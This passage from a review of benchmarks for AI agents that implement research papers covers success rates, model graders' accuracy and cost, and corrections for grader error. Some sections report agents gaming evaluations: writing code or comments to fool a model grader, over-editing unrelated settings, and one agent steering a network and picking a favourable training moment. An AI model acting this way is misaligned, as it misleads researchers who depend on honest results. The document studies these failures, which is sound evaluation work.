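
Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest success rate in the main comparison, at 33%, and Claude 4.5 Opus reached 42% in a later test. Even the best agents produced code that crashed or never finished running in about 30% of attempts, although they started from working repositories. One reason is that Edwards and colleagues did not let the agents run Python.

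Edwards and colleagues warn that stronger models make more silent errors, where the code runs but is wrong. Claude 4 Sonnet did make more of them than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but mainly because more of its code ran. A running program from Claude 4.5 Opus was about as likely to be wrong as one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about half of Claude 4.5 Opus's failures were silent, compared with a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

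Edwards and colleagues manually examined the silent errors of Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5. About two-thirds were logic errors, and the rest were wrong values, such as a wrong hyperparameter, file path or index. Most of the silent errors needed only a small local fix. Many of the harder ones came from over-editing, where the agent added faulty exception handling or changed prompts and settings unrelated to the task. Even the experts who had written the correct solutions could not always trace the cause of a wrong result.

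The best evidence that location matters came from hints about where to look, such as the name of a function to edit or a pointer to a description of the hyperparameters. These hints raised Claude 4.5 Opus's score from 42% to 62%. Adding step-by-step instructions lowered it to 50%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Agents show a similar weakness on ordinary software, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, which covers a benchmark that grades only an agent's search through the code.

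Some failures may instead come from the instructions. One extension asks the agent to measure how complex a set of programs is. The six original agents built on aider, a simpler scaffold, made 30 attempts without hints, of which 16 ran and none gave the right result. With step-by-step instructions, 18 ran and 14 gave the right result. The agents could evidently write the code once they knew which steps the expert wanted. Edwards and colleagues revised the instructions several times to remove ambiguity, but this difference suggests that they still left some choices open, and an agent that made a reasonable choice different from the expert's would be marked as failing.

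### EXP-Bench: separate scores for design, code and execution

A final result doesn't show whether an experiment was badly planned or badly programmed. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores planning and programming separately on 461 tasks from 51 papers. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the authors' repository without the scripts that answer the question. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion without seeing the paper.

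A model grader, o3-mini, compares the design, the code and the conclusion with a solution based on the paper and the original repository. A separate check runs the code in a clean environment. Kon and colleagues ran this check on only some of the tasks, partly because it is slow. The table shows three models in OpenHands.

| Model | Design | Conclusion | Code | Code runs | Code is correct and runs | Everything correct, and runs |
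|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% | 13.4% | 35.0% | 33.2% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| o3-mini | 18.4% | 21.0% | 20.3% | 15.0% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 18.2% | 15.7% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Code column reports partial credit for required components, so 35.0% doesn't mean that 35% of the programs were correct. The two columns about running code are more useful here. Of the programs checked for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.2% ran and 14.9% ran and were correct, so 18.3% ran but were wrong. That means about 55% of its running programs were wrong, compared with about 81% for o3-mini and all of them for Nova Pro.

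The most common problem with the code in this benchmark, at 39.7%, was a missing essential component, such as a data-augmentation technique or a step that filters questions. A repository can still run without such a component because the paper's existing code supplies the rest. Kon and colleagues also note that mock implementations can run successfully, and they reject attempts that use invented data.

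The 0.5% success rate understates the agents' coding ability because an error at any stage fails the whole attempt. The rate also depends on one model's judgement of whether each stage agrees with a single reference solution, so a legitimate alternative design may lose points. The separate scores are better evidence of where agents go wrong. They show that an agent can write a correct program for the wrong question, or draw a plausible conclusion from an experiment that never worked.

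### FrontierCS 2: beating the authors' code

Newer agents do much better at changing research code, but the best evidence of this comes from a test with a different aim. Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCS 2*, present 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science, nine of them in machine learning. For 47 tasks they take a repository, delete the code that implements the paper's contribution and keep it as a private reference. (These tasks come from 44 papers, because some papers supply more than one. The other task is an original problem in cryptography.)

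The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit versions of its code for a score on a development set, then chooses one as final. That version passes only if it meets the threshold for every measure on every test, including tests the agent has never seen. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%, with one attempt at each. All 12 agents in the paper failed the same 16 tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, the public leaderboard covered 20 models by December 2026, and two versions of Gemini 4 had passed 26 tasks each.

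A pass doesn't show that the agent implemented the paper's method. The thresholds reward improvement on the paper's code, so an exact copy can fail. For example, one task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for generating videos faster. The agent's version must take at most 96% as long as the paper's code while keeping almost the same image quality, so the paper's code would itself fail.

An agent can also pass by replacing the method. In a task on private database lookups, the original server sends one correction value for each group of records, although the user needs only one of these values. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced them with two checksums, from which the user can work out the missing value. This made the server's replies much shorter, and the run passed. In a task on scheduling network packets, Claude Opus 5.5 passed by moving all the counters from memory into registers, which made the circuit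 faster but larger.

GPT-6 Astra kept the overall design of SVG-EAR but measured an error that SVG-EAR predicts, and corrected a bias that the paper leaves in. Its code generated videos faster, and they were on average closer to the ideal output, but two clips missed the quality threshold, so the run failed. Mang and colleagues are measuring whether agents can improve on published work, and their rules are reasonable for that purpose. A researcher comparing a new idea with the published method would need the version that FrontierCS 2 fails.

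Like AutoExperiment, the benchmark removes much of the risk that the agent will edit the wrong part of the code. In the SVG-EAR task, the code still declares and calls the deleted functions, and the agent may edit only the files that contained them. The 58% therefore can't be compared with the 42% in RExBench, where the agent had to find the right files and match a hidden result.

### Whether existing code makes faithfulness easier

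Existing code probably makes faithful implementation easier. The best evidence is from AutoExperiment, where agents passed more often when more of the original code remained. The success rate was also lower on RECLAIM's papers without code, although those papers tended to need more computing. Much of the advantage comes from choices already made in the code, which the agent can keep without having to understand them.

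However, there is no sign that starting from a working repository prevents semantic errors in the code the agent writes. In RExBench, between 40% and 57% of the running programs from the four strongest models were wrong, which is close to the rough estimate of one half for masked functions in ResearchCodeBench. The tasks and models differ too much for a precise comparison.

The larger benefit is that the agent's version can be checked against the original program, a comparison that an implementation from scratch lacks. In the loss example, setting the new penalty's weight to zero should reproduce the original run exactly, given the same seed and deterministic code. This catches a changed batch size or a penalty that the agent accidentally added to the baseline. Setting the weight to 0.1 should raise the first loss from 0.80 to 0.85, which catches an edit that training never uses or that a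 configuration file overrides. A single batch is enough for both checks, except to catch errors that appear only later in training. A reviewer can also read the few changed lines instead of the whole program.

These checks can't establish that the penalty is the one the researcher described. If the agent misread the formula, the loss will still change when the weight does, so somebody has to work out the expected value independently. The checks also depend on the original repository being correct. Where the code already departs from the paper, as in the cases that Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected, an agent can make the requested change correctly and still produce an experiment that doesn't test the published method.

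## What expert checking costs and whether model graders can replace it

Somebody who understands the paper has to decide whether a program follows it, and that person's time is expensive. Most of the studies described so far therefore used a language model for at least part of the grading. How much we can trust their results depends on how often those models are wrong, and whether they tend to grade too leniently or too harshly.

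### The expert's bill

PaperBench needed experts to write the rubrics and to grade attempts. According to Starace and colleagues, writing a rubric and checking it with the paper's author took several weeks and many tens of hours of work. At 50 hours and $100 an hour, one rubric would cost $5,000 and all 20 would cost $100,000. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train others to write good rubrics. The best models they tried summarised papers well but couldn't write a reliable rubric from start to finish.

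A rubric can serve for years, but grading costs money with every new attempt. Experts needed tens of hours per paper in early trials. For their cost comparison, Starace and colleagues assumed 12 hours at $100 an hour, or $1,200 per attempt. The model grader, o3-mini, cost about $66 at the prices of March 2025. Three runs on each of the 20 papers make 60 attempts, so the two bills are

experts: 60 × $1,200 = $72,000

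o3-mini: 60 × $66 = $3,960.

Producing the attempts costs less than having experts grade them. A 12-hour run by o1 cost about $400, or $24,000 for all 60.

Even $72,000 is probably too low. An average rubric has 416 leaves, so 12 hours allows less than two minutes per leaf, whereas the rubric writers aimed for leaves that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The annotators in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) worked at a more realistic pace. They spent about 500 hours labelling 2,458 rubric items twice and settling the disagreements, which is roughly six minutes per label. At that pace, an average PaperBench attempt would take 42 hours to grade, and the 60 attempts would cost about $250,000. The true figure is probably in between, because an expert who grades a whole attempt has to learn the code only once.

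Asking experts to rank replications can be cheaper than asking them to grade each one, but a ranking doesn't show whether even the best replication is faithful. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) paid experts £150 a task, plus bonuses, to rank a few replications from best to worst. Equivalence tests can also be cheaper than expert grading when a paper's original code is available. SciReplicate-Bench took 12 hours of preparation per paper, which at $100 an hour comes to $1,200, the same as one expert grading. The tests can then grade any number of attempts at almost no extra cost.

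The 396 runs that started in *RECLAIM* cost $4,835 in agents' tokens and GPU time, with GPU time making up 78% of the total. That is $12.21 per run, or $66 for each of the 73 confirmed reproductions. Neither figure includes the grading by Claude Sonnet 5 or the time of the people who checked that grading. The $66 matches PaperBench's grading price only by coincidence.

### How well the PaperBench grader agrees with experts

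Starace and colleagues built a test called JudgeEval to find out whether a $66 grade is accurate. It consists of partial replications of five papers, some started from scratch and others from the papers' original code. The team graded every leaf by hand, then compared each model's grades with their own.

They report the agreement as an F1 score. Suppose the experts pass 60 leaves and the model passes 50, with 40 leaves on both lists. The model's precision is 40/50, or 80%, because that share of its passes is right. Its recall is 40/60, or 67%, because it found that share of the leaves that deserved a pass. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

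F1 = 2 × 40 / (50 + 60) ≈ 0.73.

Perfect agreement gives 1. The table shows the scores on JudgeEval, averaged over the papers.

| Grader | Cost per attempt | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
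| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini because it nearly matched o1 for less than a tenth of the price, and they call it a reasonable substitute for a human grader. That is fair for Result Match leaves, where it scored 0.94. On Code Development leaves it scored 0.72, only about halfway from random guessing to perfect agreement. So the grader is weakest at judging whether the code correctly implements the method, which is the question closest to faithfulness. Using o1 instead raised the score by only 0.02.

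The gap between leaf types makes sense because checking whether one method's recorded score is above another's mostly requires reading a table, while checking a loss function requires understanding an equation, finding the code that implements it and working out what the rest of the program passes to that code.

The scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. They are based on five papers, one of which has only 13 Result Match leaves. Starace and colleagues also treat their own grades as perfect and don't report how often two experts would agree, so some of the grades they count as model errors may be their own mistakes.

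An F1 score also doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. The model in the example is too strict, but if it passed 60 leaves and the experts passed 50, with the same 40 in common, it would be too lenient and F1 would still be 0.73. Wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out in an average Replication Score.

A model grader can be good enough to compare average scores, where its errors can cancel, and still be nearly useless for certifying that a single program is faithful. Suppose a program must satisfy 20 core requirements, and the grader judges each one correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. A program that satisfies all 20 would pass every check only 12% of the time. Even with 99% accuracy on each requirement, it would pass them all only 82% of the time.

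### Cheaper grading with pruned rubrics

Starace and colleagues also tried to reduce the $66 grading cost. They pruned the rubric by merging everything below a certain depth into one long requirement, which the model scores from 0 to 1. When they graded one attempt this way, pruning at depth three made grading ten times cheaper and kept the overall score close to the unpruned one. They call the results preliminary and also saw cases where pruning worked badly.

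Later studies give reasons to be careful. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports written by agents, model graders matched human graders about 20 percentage points more often when both marked items pass or fail than when they could also give partial credit. Pruning replaces pass-or-fail leaves with partial credit. Peng and colleagues found that graders were less accurate when asked about several items at once. On records of coding agents' work, every model they tested lost accuracy once a request contained four or five items, often by ten points or more.

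A pruned rubric can also give a similar total score while hiding which errors the agent made. For example, one pruned branch of the FRE rubric might cover the 32 reward bins together with the encoder's layers and inputs. A score of 0.8 on that branch wouldn't show whether the agent lost 0.2 for a harmless detail or for a single line that makes the encoder wrong.

### The check on RECLAIM's auditor

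*RECLAIM* checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 5, on a larger scale. Three people scored all 396 runs using the same evidence and rubric, without seeing the model's scores. If their verdicts are treated as correct, the model had an F1 of 0.82 in identifying which runs counted as reproductions.

If the human graders had also confirmed 73 runs, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that they and the model agreed on about 60 of them and that each confirmed about 13 the other did not. The model's estimate of the overall success rate would be correct because its errors cancel out, but about 13 of the 73 reproductions it confirmed would be wrong.

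Salunkhe and colleagues report their 0.82 alongside PaperBench's 0.83, but the two numbers aren't really comparable. The 0.82 is for verdicts on whole runs, which usually depend on one measured number and where it came from, while PaperBench's 0.83 is for single requirements, many of them about code. Only one person graded each run in *RECLAIM*, so the check can't show how often two people would have reached the same verdict.

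### How often experts agree with each other

The more often experts agree with each other, the less impressive an F1 of 0.82 is. Peng and colleagues measured agreement on short, clear requirements. Hired annotators and an internal group independently labelled all 2,458 items and agreed on 90.4% of them. About a third of the items concern coding agents, for instance whether an agent used its tools properly or obeyed a project's rules.

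On these coding items, the best model, GPT-5.4, had a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, and the human groups averaged 90.5%. Balanced accuracy averages how often a grader passes items that should pass and how often it fails items that should fail. So by mid-2026 a model could check a clear requirement about as well as a trained annotator, even in records that averaged 49,000 tokens.

This is encouraging, but the items were easier to judge than faithfulness. Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6% of original items that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and ambiguous requirements are the ones people argue about when judging faithfulness. None of the items covered whether code matches a paper's equations.

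Experts agree much less when the question is broad. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had 50 people with graduate training compare pairs of research reports written by agents. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The model grader, GPT-5.5, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the 68% is uncertain (95% interval 54% to 80%), but there is no sign that the model was worse than a typical expert. The bigger problem is that the experts agreed too little to provide a clear standard for judging the model. Splitting a judgement into narrow requirements, as a rubric does, looks like a better use of expert time than asking for an overall opinion.

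### Strict and lenient graders

Graders with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues found two common ones: accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, and adding conditions that the requirement doesn't contain. When checking the FRE encoder, a lenient grader might see a function called `discretize` and pass the program without counting the bins. A strict one might fail a program because its variable names differ from the paper's, much as the grader in LMR-Bench rejected functions that human experts accepted.

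GPT-5.4 graded the coding items more strictly than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did. The items that any two of them misgraded overlapped by only 20.6% on average. A benchmark's reported success rate can therefore change when its builders switch graders, even if the new grader is just as accurate. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which tests agents on replicating social science, scores from GPT-4o and GPT-5 correlated at only 0.403. *RECLAIM* cites a more extreme case from AI-Researcher, a system that writes whole papers. The share of its papers rated comparable to human work ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on which model rated them.

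Asking the same model to grade several times and taking the majority verdict helps a little. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came within three to five votes. Voting corrects random errors, but not a requirement that the model misreads the same way every time. A panel of different models might do better because their errors overlap little.

### Agreement between models and deceptive submissions

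Checking one model grader against another needs no experts, but agreement between them isn't enough to show that they grade correctly. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol graded the same 306 runs by AI scientists, and their overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.91. But when the researchers removed or reversed the evidence behind an answer, the graders' scores only partly reflected the change.

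The two models may agree partly because they saw the same shortened records. The grading program cut every message and tool output to its first 1,200 characters and dropped the middle of long records. If the decisive line of a log comes after the cutoff, both models will miss it and agree with each other anyway.

Deliberate deception is a harder test for model graders, and there is little evidence on how well they handle it. None of the checks above used research code written to fool the grader, and Starace and colleagues leave such tests to future work. The danger is well known in grading outside research code. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites an experiment in which "null models", which give the same output whatever the question, achieved surprisingly high win rates on some automatically graded benchmarks. A research agent could try something similar by writing a comment above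 each function to say that it implements the paper's equation exactly. Such a comment might mislead a model reading the code, though it would not affect the result of an equivalence test.

*RECLAIM* instructs its auditor to treat the agent's report as a set of unverified claims, which gives it some protection against this. The auditor disqualified 53 runs for serious violations, about one in seven of those it graded, even though the agents hadn't trained against it. Training against a grader would give an agent plenty of practice at writing code that looks right, so I expect a grader's measured accuracy to fall once people use it as a training signal.

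### Evidence of fast progress from policy research

The JudgeEval scores date from early 2025, and automated checking has since improved quickly in at least one other field. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott needed a way to check 1,000 AI-written economics papers on the effects of public policies. They built CRED, a benchmark of policy papers with planted errors (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2026), and measured recall, the share of those errors that a model finds. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About 18 months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

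The 99% recall applies to papers with a single planted error. Models found a smaller share when a paper contained several, and papers with several discrepancies were common in the hand-checked sample from *SciCoQA*. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a checker that objected to every sentence would score 100%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott studied false alarms only with an earlier model, so the 99% has no matching precision figure. They also found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to show which papers still need a human reader.

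Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones, as they were for GPT-5 in *SciCoQA*. Judging by CRED, current models would probably beat o3-mini's 0.72 on Code Development leaves, but measuring by how much would require a new round of expert grading on research code.

### Correcting a reported rate

A grader with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how many programs are faithful. Its sensitivity is the share of faithful programs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of unfaithful programs that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

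true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader passes 45% of an agent's running programs, with a specificity of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.85 (all invented values). The estimate is

(0.45 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.65 ≈ 0.38.

Counting 1,000 running programs shows where the other seven points come from.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
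|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 327 | 123 | 450 |
| Grader fails | 58 | 492 | 550 |
| Total | 385 | 615 | 1,000 |

The grader wrongly passes 123 programs and wrongly fails 58. Without correcting for these errors, 55% of the programs that run would appear to be wrong, when the real share is 62%.

The two error rates affect the estimate differently. With a specificity of 0.85 and a sensitivity of 0.80, the same observed 45% gives an estimate of 46%. Both graders have a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, so a study that publishes only an accuracy or F1 score doesn't give readers enough to correct the rate.

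The direction of the bias also depends on how good the agent is. The grader in the table overestimates the success rate when the true rate is below 57% and underestimates it when the true rate is higher. It would pass 20% of the programs from an agent that never wrote a faithful one. Low success rates on hard benchmarks are therefore especially likely to be inflated. The grader also shrinks differences between agents, so a true lead of 10 points would be measured as 6.5.

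### How large an expert sample has to be

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, experts grade a sample of programs that the model also grades, then count how often the model was right on the faithful programs and on the unfaithful ones. With 100 programs of each kind, the 95% interval around the 38% estimate runs from about 30% to 47%, even if the model has graded so many other programs that the 45% is exact. With ten of each, the interval runs from about 12% to 65%, which is too wide to be much use.

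The experts could instead grade 200 randomly chosen programs without the model and report the share that were faithful. The interval would then be narrower, from about 32% to 45%. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a model's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% for the model to improve the estimate. With both at 89.4%, the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.4 on the coding items, the model improves the estimate when the true rate is between about 19% and 81%. None of the seven graders that Lee and colleagues tested was good enough on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, but even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

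A study can also combine expert checks with model grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines an estimator that starts from the experts' pass rate on their sample, then adjusts it according to whether the model's pass rate is higher on the full set than on that sample. The adjustment gets less weight when the model's grades predict the experts' grades poorly. In Fiedler's simulations, the estimator's intervals stayed reliable even with weak graders.

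Cost is the main obstacle. Expert grading of 200 PaperBench attempts would cost $240,000 at $1,200 each, more than three times the bill for all 60 attempts in the earlier example. The correction makes more sense for single leaves, since checking 200 of them at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours and costs $5,000. But leaves from one program tend to pass or fail together, so the sample should cover many programs and papers, and experts then need more time to learn unfamiliar code.

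### What the correction can't fix

The formula gives unreliable estimates when the grader is weak. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, the denominator is 0.15, so a 3-point error in the observed rate becomes a 20-point error in the estimate. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator with the result and treating the estimate with caution when the denominator is small.

Error rates measured on one agent may also be wrong for another. Suppose a newer agent writes more convincing code, so that the grader's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.70, while the true rate stays at 38%. The grader now passes 51% of the programs. Anyone who corrects this figure with the old error rates will get an estimate of 48% and report an improvement of almost ten points when there was none. Fiedler found a real case with biology exam questions, where reusing one model's error rates for another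 made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. Each new agent therefore needs its own expert-graded sample, at least until someone has shown that the error rates are stable across agents.

The formula corrects the overall rate but not the verdicts on individual programs. In the table above, 123 of the 450 programs that passed (27%) are unfaithful, and the formula doesn't show which ones. A researcher who wants to build on a particular program still has to check it.

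Finally, the formula treats the experts' grades as the truth. Experts who disagree about what a paper leaves open will produce different error rates for the same model, so they have to agree on one standard first. Experts also miss errors, as the human graders in LMR-Bench did. If they and the model overlook the same semantic errors, implementations with those errors will count as correct passes in the sample, and the corrected rate will still be too high. Where the paper's original code is available, running equivalence tests on part of the sample would catch some of these errors.

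## How results have changed across model generations

Coding agents have improved a great deal since Starace and colleagues published the first PaperBench scores in April 2025, but it is hard to tell how much better they have become at implementing papers faithfully. A fair comparison would change only the model and keep the papers, grader, scaffold and time limit the same, whereas most published scores differ in several of these respects.

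### PaperBench scores after the original paper

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), a report on the abilities and risks of the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, compares several of the company's models on ten of the 20 papers. OpenAI chose papers that need less than 10 GB of outside data, scored single attempts and turned off web browsing. GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and set a new record among OpenAI's models. The comparison is fair because it used the same test for all three, but it covers only about two months of releases.

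GPT-5.2-Codex only tied with GPT-5.2 Thinking on a benchmark where models reproduce changes that OpenAI's staff made to the company's own code and hidden tests grade the results. It did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a set of machine learning competitions. A higher PaperBench score therefore doesn't mean that a model has become better at research programming in general.

By March 2026, OpenAI had dropped PaperBench from its tests for AI self-improvement. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking lists the competitions, a set of changes to a large internal repository, and questions about internal research problems. PaperBench scores for later models come mostly from outside researchers, who tend to use the cheaper Code-Dev variant and often shorten it further.

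*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a smaller "lite" set of Code-Dev papers and stops its two baseline agents after one hour because they gained little from more time in the original study. That was true of the models of early 2025, but a one-hour limit would give too low a score to a newer model that can use a second hour to find its mistakes.

| Scores from | Papers | Leaves graded | Conditions |
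|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues, April 2025 | All 20 | All three types | 12 hours, with web access |
| *What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, October 2025 | Lite subset | Code Development only | One hour for the baseline agents |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Ten with small datasets | All three types | Single attempts, no browsing |
| Hu and colleagues, August 2026 | All 20 | Code Development only | One run per paper, with up to five rounds of repair |

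No two rows have the same settings. Scores rise from 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first row to 73.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last, but much of that rise probably comes from the change of test. In the original study, switching to Code-Dev alone raised o1's score by 19 points.

### Gains from the model and gains from the scaffold

Hu and colleagues ran their own system, ReproAgent, on all 20 papers with the same repair limits each time, and changed either the model or one part of the scaffold, so these runs can be compared with one another.

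| Model | Scaffold | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | ReproAgent without code from related repositories | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | ReproAgent without the list of the paper's requirements | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Complete ReproAgent | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Complete ReproAgent | 73.7% |

Replacing Gemini with Claude added 34 points, and Claude scored higher on all 20 papers. Each part of the scaffold added 14 to 18 points to Gemini's score. Changing the model had a larger effect here, but a scaffold alone can raise scores enough to be mistaken for the effect of a new model generation. The two models also come from different companies, so the 34-point difference doesn't measure progress between generations.

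The two parts of the scaffold, a list of requirements and a set of related repositories, help in different ways. On a paper about image masks, Gemini's score fell from 53.8% to 21.3% without the list. Its code still had a working structure but lacked the baselines and variants that the paper names, so the scaffold had prevented code that runs but is wrong. On a paper about adapting image generators, the score fell from 50.6% to 13.9% without the related repositories. These contain other people's code, mostly for methods that the paper cites, and supply conventions that the paper leaves out. Part of the gain therefore comes from information that isn't in the paper.

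Hu and colleagues also list Gemini at 19.3% with a basic scaffold and 30.5% with AiScientist, a rival system. They took both figures from another paper, so part of ReproAgent's lead over these systems may come from a difference in grading.

Even two scaffolds with the same model and almost the same average score can differ widely on individual papers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the *DeepCode* system averaged 73.5% and ReproAgent 73.7%, but their scores on each paper differed by almost ten points on average. *DeepCode* scored 92.5% to ReproAgent's 75.7% on one paper, and 64.4% to 86.4% on another. A study that tested only a few of the 20 papers could have found either system clearly better.

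### CORE-Bench and the rerunning of released code

Results have improved most clearly on CORE-Bench, where agents must install and run a paper's released code, then answer questions about the output. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, agents failed most of its hardest tasks. *RECLAIM*, citing Nadgir and colleagues (2026), reports that recent models had "effectively saturated" it by 2026.

The gains on CORE-Bench reflect progress in getting code to run. Agents are given each paper's original code, so an agent that gets it working usually has a faithful implementation as well. The results show that the share of programs that run can rise almost to its maximum when someone else has already implemented the method faithfully.

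CORE-Bench also includes only papers whose results other people could already reproduce from the code. *RECLAIM* doesn't apply this filter, and the best agent it tested reproduced only 41% of the papers with released code, data and weights, although Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that the files were accessible. They didn't test the strongest agents, which might do far better. Still, the saturation of CORE-Bench, where the code is known to work, doesn't show that agents can rerun whatever researchers release.

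Many papers also release less than CORE-Bench requires. *RECLAIM*'s classifier fully checked 687 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, and only 33% had released code, data and weights. Another 44% lacked the weights, and 13% had no code but used public data. For that last group, an agent has to build the method from the text, and no agent in that benchmark scored above 15% on this task.

### Training an agent to replicate papers

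Falck and colleagues trained an agent, Faraday, specifically to replicate research results, whereas the earlier gains came from general-purpose models. Their task set, Replica, contains 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has to recreate the figure by running the experiment. It has one hour and a seventh of a GPU, so it often has to design a smaller version of the experiment. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday on 242 tasks from machine learning papers and held back 68 from papers that apply AI to the sciences.

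Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. It plans the experiments and hands much of the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs the far larger GPT-5.5. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the held-out tasks 60% of the time. Its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. On the machine learning tasks it had trained on, it beat both models 73% of the time.

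The training explains this result, because the untrained Qwen model did worst of all the agents despite having the same scaffold and the same help from Codex. Better instructions would not have been enough. When Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds using the grader's feedback, the score barely changed.

### What the reward measures

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate rubric for each task, without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, was the grader. It had ten minutes to inspect the agent's files, the record of its work and the original figure, and it could rerun the code. It gave a score from 0 to 1 for each of five things:

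- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and avoided cheating

The reward is the average of the five scores, and during training it is also averaged over three separate gradings. The training program makes eight attempts at a task and adjusts the model to favour the choices made in the highest-scoring attempts. The grader also estimates how much each step contributed, so a good decision early in a long attempt gets more credit than a routine command.

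Faithful implementation counts for only a fifth of this reward. Suppose an attempt with a wrong loss function gets 0.3 for implementation and 0.9 for everything else. A faithful attempt with a rougher figure and fewer experiments gets 0.9 for implementation and 0.7 for everything else. Their rewards are

wrong loss: (0.3 + 4 × 0.9) / 5 = 0.78

faithful: (0.9 + 4 × 0.7) / 5 = 0.74.

Training would favour the wrong program. In practice, a grader that notices the wrong loss would probably also give that program lower marks for supporting the claim, which would rank it below the other one. If the grader doesn't notice, the wrong program gets a high mark for implementation too.

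Falck and colleagues have evidence that Faraday learned more than how to score well with the grader. In one task, a network had to learn to produce a regular rhythm, but training failed at first. Codex began to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found training settings that worked. In GPT-5.5's attempt, the agent steered the network towards the desired output and then picked a favourable moment from the training run. Human experts also reviewed 41 cases in which the grader strongly preferred Faraday, and ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of them.

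Those 41 cases are not a random sample, so they can't show which agent experts prefer on average, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. The grader scored Faraday above both rivals on the depth of its experiments, support for the claim and likeness of the figure, but only level with Claude on implementation and integrity, the part of the score closest to faithfulness.

There is also reason to doubt the grader's verdicts. Falck and colleagues compared rankings on tasks where their grader disagreed most with a simpler one. Assuming no ties, their correlations imply that the grader and an expert put two attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, two experts did so about 65% of the time, and the grader repeated its own ordering about 83% of the time. These cases were deliberately difficult, but a grader that is this consistent and agrees only modestly with experts gives an agent plenty of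 opportunity to learn what scores well with the grader rather than what experts would rank highly.

GPT-5.5 also graded the final comparison, so higher scores could reflect better replications or a closer match to GPT-5.5's grading biases. Regrading the held-out attempts with a different model would help, and equivalence tests on papers with released code would help more. The training seems to have made a small model much better at running experiments, but its effect on faithful implementation is still unclear.

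### PaperBenchX

In October 2026 UniPat AI released PaperBenchX, a 93-paper benchmark. The best of the ten combinations of model and scaffold used GPT-6 Astra and fully replicated 13.98% of the papers. 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), a Chinese news report, contrasts this result with OpenAI's successes in mathematics.

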